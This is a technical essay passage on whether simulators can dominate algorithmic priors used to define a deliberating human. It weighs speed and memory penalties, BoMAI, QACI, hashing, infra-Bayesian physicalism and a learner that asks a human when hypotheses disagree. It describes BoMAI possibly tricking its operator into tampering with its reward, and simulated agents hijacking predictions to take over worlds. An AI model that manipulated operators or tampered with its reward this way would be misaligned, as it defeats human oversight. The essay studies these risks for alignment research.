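Schmidhuber's version is the same sum, up to a constant factor, with 2^(−2ℓ(p)) in place of 2^(−ℓ(p)). It comes from a procedure that runs every program of length ℓ up to i for 2^(i−ℓ) steps in phase i, so a program that needs t steps first finishes in phase ℓ + log₂ t. The weight halves with each phase and halves again with each bit of length. Since each extra bit also delays the program by one phase, length counts twice. A 300-bit advantage in length becomes a 600-bit advantage, which favors the simulator.

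Suppose a program simulates our universe on the Planck-scale grid, with one step for each cell at each moment. With about 2^614 cells and 2^202 moments, it takes about 2^816 steps, so the running time adds about 816 bits. If the simulator is instead located later in our universe, the program must run the same history and then continue. It always takes longer, but the added penalty is only the logarithm of the extra work. The table applies Filan and colleagues' variant to a simulation hypothesis that starts with a 300-bit lead.

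| Simulator | Work relative to the physics hypothesis | Extra bits | Shorter hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| In our universe, at an age of 22 billion years | 1.6 times | 0.7 | Simulation, by 299 bits |
| In our universe, at a million times its present age | A million times | 20 | Simulation, by 280 bits |
| In another universe that spends one part in 2^60 of its computation on ours | 2^60 times | 60 | Simulation, by 240 bits |
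| In our universe, at step 10^1000 | About 10^939 times | 3,120 | Physics, by 2,820 bits |

The penalty on running time cancels the simulator's lead only if the simulator's program runs at least 2^300 times longer than the physics hypothesis. The penalty therefore outweighs that lead if the simulator waits until step 10^1000, but hardly affects a simulator who acts in the next few billion years.

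The physics hypothesis may even take longer to run than its rival, because it computes every cell, whereas simulators in a smaller universe could skip our empty space and compute only what the record depends on. Quantum mechanics widens the gap. The general method for computing the exact state of n interacting two-state particles keeps track of about 2^n numbers, so each particle adds about one bit to the running-time penalty. The observable universe has some 10^80 atoms, so the penalty for simulating it exactly on an ordinary computer might be on the order of 10^80 bits. A lookup table for a million-bit record needs about a million bits, plus 20 for running time. The table would then get more weight than the physics hypothesis, even though it can't sensibly predict what follows the record.

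Our physics might be easier to compute than this. An account of the speed prior published by Serious Science assumes that the history of our universe comes from a program sampled from the speed prior or from a prior that the speed prior dominates. That would favour a universe with a fast program, but nobody has found one for ours.

Unlike the universal prior, a speed prior lets more data change the odds between two programs that both print the record, because their running times can grow at different rates while their lengths stay the same. Filan and colleagues prove that a program's share goes to zero in the long run if its running time grows faster than that of some other program for the same sequence. A simulation therefore loses its share if its slowdown relative to the physics hypothesis keeps growing, but one that always takes a thousand times as long has only a constant penalty of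 ten bits.

The drift could also favour the simulator. A civilisation with a fast approximation of the person would take a long time to develop, but it could then print each further bit faster than a program that runs the whole universe. Christiano raised this possibility in comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), a post in which Cohen paid prizes for good objections. He received $35 for it, and Wei Dai received $120 for the point that simulated aliens who predict accurately might have a short description.

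Cohen replied that any method the aliens found would take fewer bits than the aliens and their universe, so a program could use the method directly, without them. Dai doubted that the aliens would apply a general method at all, since they would look for worlds that they could take over and that were worth taking over. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes a similar difficulty with trained AI systems. It argues that fast learners tend to find the simplest solutions, which brings back the simplicity prior.

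A speed prior also causes a problem for H, who may think for centuries. If the time penalty covers the response as well as the record, a hypothesis gains one bit whenever a quick answer halves its total running time, which would favor a simulator who answers at once. The definition could avoid this by applying the penalty only to the record.

Both versions are computable, Schmidhuber's in exponential time and the variant in doubly exponential time. This removes one objection to the argument about simulators, because they could in principle simulate a world where somebody actually runs the prior.

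### Limits on computation and memory

Christiano warned in 2011 of another problem besides simulators with vast resources. If the universe has a short description, the best specification of a human will consist mostly of that description and contain little information about the human alone. A bounded complexity measure would address both problems by considering only programs that stay within a fixed number of steps or amount of memory, enough to simulate a brain and a room but not a universe.

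The limit excludes simulators who depend on cosmic history and, for the same reason, the physics hypothesis. That leaves the local simulation, whose starting state takes 86 billion bits even at one bit per neuron. A lookup table is shorter until the record contains more than 86 billion bits that the local simulation can predict. The definition would therefore need an enormous record, and H would be only as good as the shortest model that fits that record.

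Cohen's early work on BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) shows how programs can avoid a penalty on computation. In one version, a world-model's weight was multiplied by a factor β for each computation step it took while the agent was acting. Christiano assumed that the intended model needed at least 10^15 steps and that β was below 0.999, which makes the penalty at least 1.4 trillion bits. But the penalty did not apply to steps used to construct the model, so a program could compute the predictions for the first N episodes in advance and store them in a table. This takes a constant number of bits plus those needed to specify N.

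The intended model would win only once the number of episodes reached the largest number that a program of about a trillion bits could specify, and the penalty would have no effect before then. Cohen accepted the point. He estimated a chance of about one in five that simulators would dominate this prior at some finite time, which he considered very high, so he replaced the prior.

The published design of BoMAI, in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), uses a prior that penalizes memory use. BoMAI works in a sealed room with a human operator and cares only about its reward in the current episode, which ends before the door opens, so it should have no reason to influence the outside world. But it might believe that its reward is whatever a certain memory cell contains, and try to trick the operator into getting someone to tamper with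 that cell later.

The prior discourages such beliefs by giving each world-model a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it may use during an episode. If β is one half, each cell halves the weight, which is equivalent to adding one bit of description length. A model that needs a thousand extra cells to keep track of the outside world therefore has its weight reduced by a factor of 2^1000. Cohen and colleagues assume that every sufficiently accurate unwanted model needs more memory than the true one. Under this assumption, they prove that the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

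As evidence for the assumption, they report that the memory use of above-median agents on the OpenAI Gym Leaderboard, a ranking of learning programs, increases with environment size. This supports a general link between size and memory but doesn't directly test the assumption about unwanted models. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, add that their result requires a limit on memory rather than time.

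The memory penalty does little against Christiano's simulators. Between episodes, a program may use a second tape of unlimited length without penalty. It can run a whole universe there, simulators included, and store on the limited tape only what it needs for the next episode. A physics hypothesis can do the same, so L and c barely change. If the second tape also carried a penalty of one bit per cell, each program would incur about 2^614 extra bits on the Planck-scale grid, and a lookup table would easily receive more weight than either.

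BoMAI also plans with only the most probable world-model, so many simulation hypotheses that are each slightly longer than the physics hypothesis can't combine their weights. This doesn't help if a single simulation hypothesis is 300 bits shorter. Christiano suspected that, under most possible laws of physics, the most probable model would contain simulators.

### A random string beside the person

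Another approach keeps the same prior but gives every program a hint z about where to look, which doesn't count toward the program's length. The relevant length for the person's data x is then K(x|z). Suppose z is a random string of 1,000 bits that somebody has stored on a disk beside the person. A program can search its simulated universe for z and read the person's data at a fixed distance from it. Searching for a pattern saved no bits when the program had to contain the pattern, but here the program receives the pattern as input.

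The string is long enough to be unique within one history. The Planck-scale grid has about 2^816 combinations of place and time, so for any one way of reading strings, the chance of an accidental copy is about 2^(−184). If all quantum branches exist, the string occurs in many of them, and the search has to stay within one branch or favour the likelier ones. With the earlier guesses of 50 bits for the search and 64 for the reading rule, L falls from 400 bits to 114.

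Tamsin Leake's proposal, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), uses this idea to define a goal for an AI system. A person receives a large file of random data, works at a computer for a fixed interval, perhaps a day, and saves an answer file. The random file is used to locate this event in a mathematical description of our world. The goal is then defined by what the answer file would have contained if a real question had replaced the random data.

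A question can include the answer from an earlier interval, so the deliberation can continue over as many days as necessary. The AI system then pursues the goal that the deliberation produces. QACI puts the person in a more ordinary situation than Christiano's H, since only the contents of a file differ from what really happened. But the reading rule must also be able to overwrite a file, which adds to L.

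The main objection is that a simulator can copy the string. A future civilisation that has the random file could write it into an output channel, followed by an answer it chose. If it did this for every such file in its archive, the supplied string would select the right one, and s would fall to almost zero.

If the search takes 50 bits under both hypotheses, the physics hypothesis needs another 64 to read an ordinary disk. If the simulator's prepared format needs only 20, the totals are 114 and 70 bits in addition to the laws. The simulation hypothesis is then shorter by 44 bits, which gives it odds of about 2 × 10^13 to 1. The string greatly reduces its lead in this example, but some lead remains because its reading rule is shorter.

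One could instruct the program to use the earliest copy, since the original file predates any reproduction by a later civilisation. This works only if the definition also specifies what counts as a copy. If each program may choose its own rule for reading the string, a simulator can write the string in a form that no earlier object used, so that its copy is the earliest under that rule. Specifying the rule in advance would prevent this, but would require describing exactly how a file on a disk appears in terms of fundamental physics.

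### Wei Dai's hash

Wei Dai suggested a change to Christiano's definition that tests a different assumption without changing the count. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a longer one in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. In Dai's variant, the definition contains a hash of the brain data, recovers the data by brute force, and then proceeds as before. If the recovery succeeds, H is the same mathematical object, and every program competing to define H has the same length as before.

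If the brute-force search tries simple strings first, the hash would have to be longer than the shortest description of the data, including all their noise. A 256-bit hash would be too short, because some program of roughly 256 bits will print a different string with the same hash by chance.

Dai wanted to show that an AI system may not be able to reason about a definition as well as the people who wrote it. They know that H is a person and would probably object to torture, but a system that sees only the hash can't infer this from the definition. Christiano's original essay had argued that even a system unable to reason this way could notice that humans have good models of one another and use those models, or ask people. Dai doubted that either would work, because the system would first need a usable model of a human, and nobody could explain to it formally what torture means.

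The hash is a much smaller obstacle for a simulator in our future who has the original record, because they can easily compute the hash from it. So a definition can become harder for the AI system to understand without becoming harder for a simulator to exploit.

### Leaving out the reading rule

Vanessa Kosoy proposes dropping reading rules. She argues that a rule connecting physics to an observer's data may take more bits than the laws of physics. The laws apply everywhere in the same form, while the rule must describe how one observer's input arises from them. If she is right and the laws take 16,000 bits, as Hutter conjectured, L is over 16,000 bits instead of 400. With c and s unchanged, a simulator in our universe would lead by more than 15,900 bits.

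Vanessa Kosoy's alternative is infra-Bayesian physicalism. Infra-Bayesianism represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions and judges a plan by its worst expected result within the set. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she names an update rule as one contribution of the theory. The interview's example is a person who decides today what to do if the sun shines tomorrow, and still wants to do it when the sun shines. Kosoy credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with an equivalent rule, which they expressed earlier in different mathematics.

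In the physicalist part, a hypothesis describes a universe together with the outputs of programs, rather than predicting a stream of observations. A mathematical operation then determines which programs the universe runs. Roughly, a universe runs a program if the universe's physical state would have been different had the program's output been different. An observer asks which universes run its own program with its own past inputs, so the hypothesis needs neither an address nor a reading rule.

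This removes L and c from the ledger. If a simulator in our future runs the person's program again, the same hypothesis covers both the brain and the simulation, so they no longer compete. If a simulator copies the data without running the program, the copy doesn't count as an instance of the person. The theory's protection against simulators in another universe is less clear, because P' may still be smaller than P.

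The theory identifies an observer by a program, so it is hard to apply to the definition of H. An AI system can know its own code, but the person's program is what Christiano's definition was supposed to identify. Kosoy's later proposal, PreDCA, has the AI system look for agents whose choices determined whether the system would exist, and then infer what they want. This replaces the record with a test for agency, which also needs an exact definition.

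It also restricts what an agent can value. In the original version, an agent can't prefer that a program not run, so it can't consider a universe worse for containing an additional tortured mind. Christiano's hope that H would give a low number to a world full of torture depends on that preference.

### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

Cohen's 2021 post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents a program that learns to imitate a human by observing the human's actions. The design is meant to stop harmful hypotheses from determining what the program does, even if they have a large share of the weight. At each step, the program takes every hypothesis whose weight is above a threshold and gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the human what to do.

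Suppose there are two possible actions, and one hypothesis gives the first a probability of 90 percent while another gives it 10 percent. The lowest probability for each action is then 10 percent, so the program requests help the remaining 80 percent of the time. If both hypotheses give the first action 90 percent, the program never requests help. As long as the true hypothesis is above the threshold, no action can be more likely than it is under that hypothesis, however much weight a simulator has.

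The ledger then determines how often the human has to answer. If harmful hypotheses together have R times the weight of the true one, the threshold must be low enough to include a hypothesis with about 1/R of the weight. Simulators can divide their weight into about R parts, each as heavy as the true hypothesis, and have one part disagree at a time. Each request exposes and eliminates only that part, so they can force about R requests. An R of a thousand would be tolerable. If R were 2^100 and the human answered one request per second, the requests could continue for about 4 × 10^22 years.

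Christiano thought there was a significant probability that the ratio was 2^100 or more. The worked example has an even worse ratio of 2^300. In Cohen's earlier estimates for a camera, however, the direct program was 66 bits shorter than the program with agents, so the simulators would have only about 2^(−66) times the direct program's weight and could hardly force any requests. Whether the method is practical therefore depends on the same disputed bit counts.

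Kosoy had expected the ratio to be bounded, but agreed with Christiano that this wasn't enough. A simulation hypothesis can explain why an AI system finds itself at a moment suitable for an attack, which makes the reading rule much shorter. She then sketched a new prior in which a program drawn from the universal prior supplies the physics and a second, randomly chosen machine turns its output into observations. The second machine is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states, and the prior allows that number to be very large. This is meant to leave ample room for reading rules that are complicated but easy to compute, so that a simulator gains little from having a simple one.

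Kosoy thought it should be possible to prove a theorem along these lines. But a particular complicated automaton is still unlikely to be drawn at random. The address also still has to be specified. An automaton counting through 2^336 places would need about 2^336 states, so the physics program would have to supply the address, which takes 336 bits in the worked example.

Even a low ratio would not make the imitation learner's method work for H. The learner is safe because a real human answers when the hypotheses disagree, but no real human can answer for H. The definition could leave H's response blank when they disagree. A simulator above the threshold could then no longer choose the response, but it could still block it.
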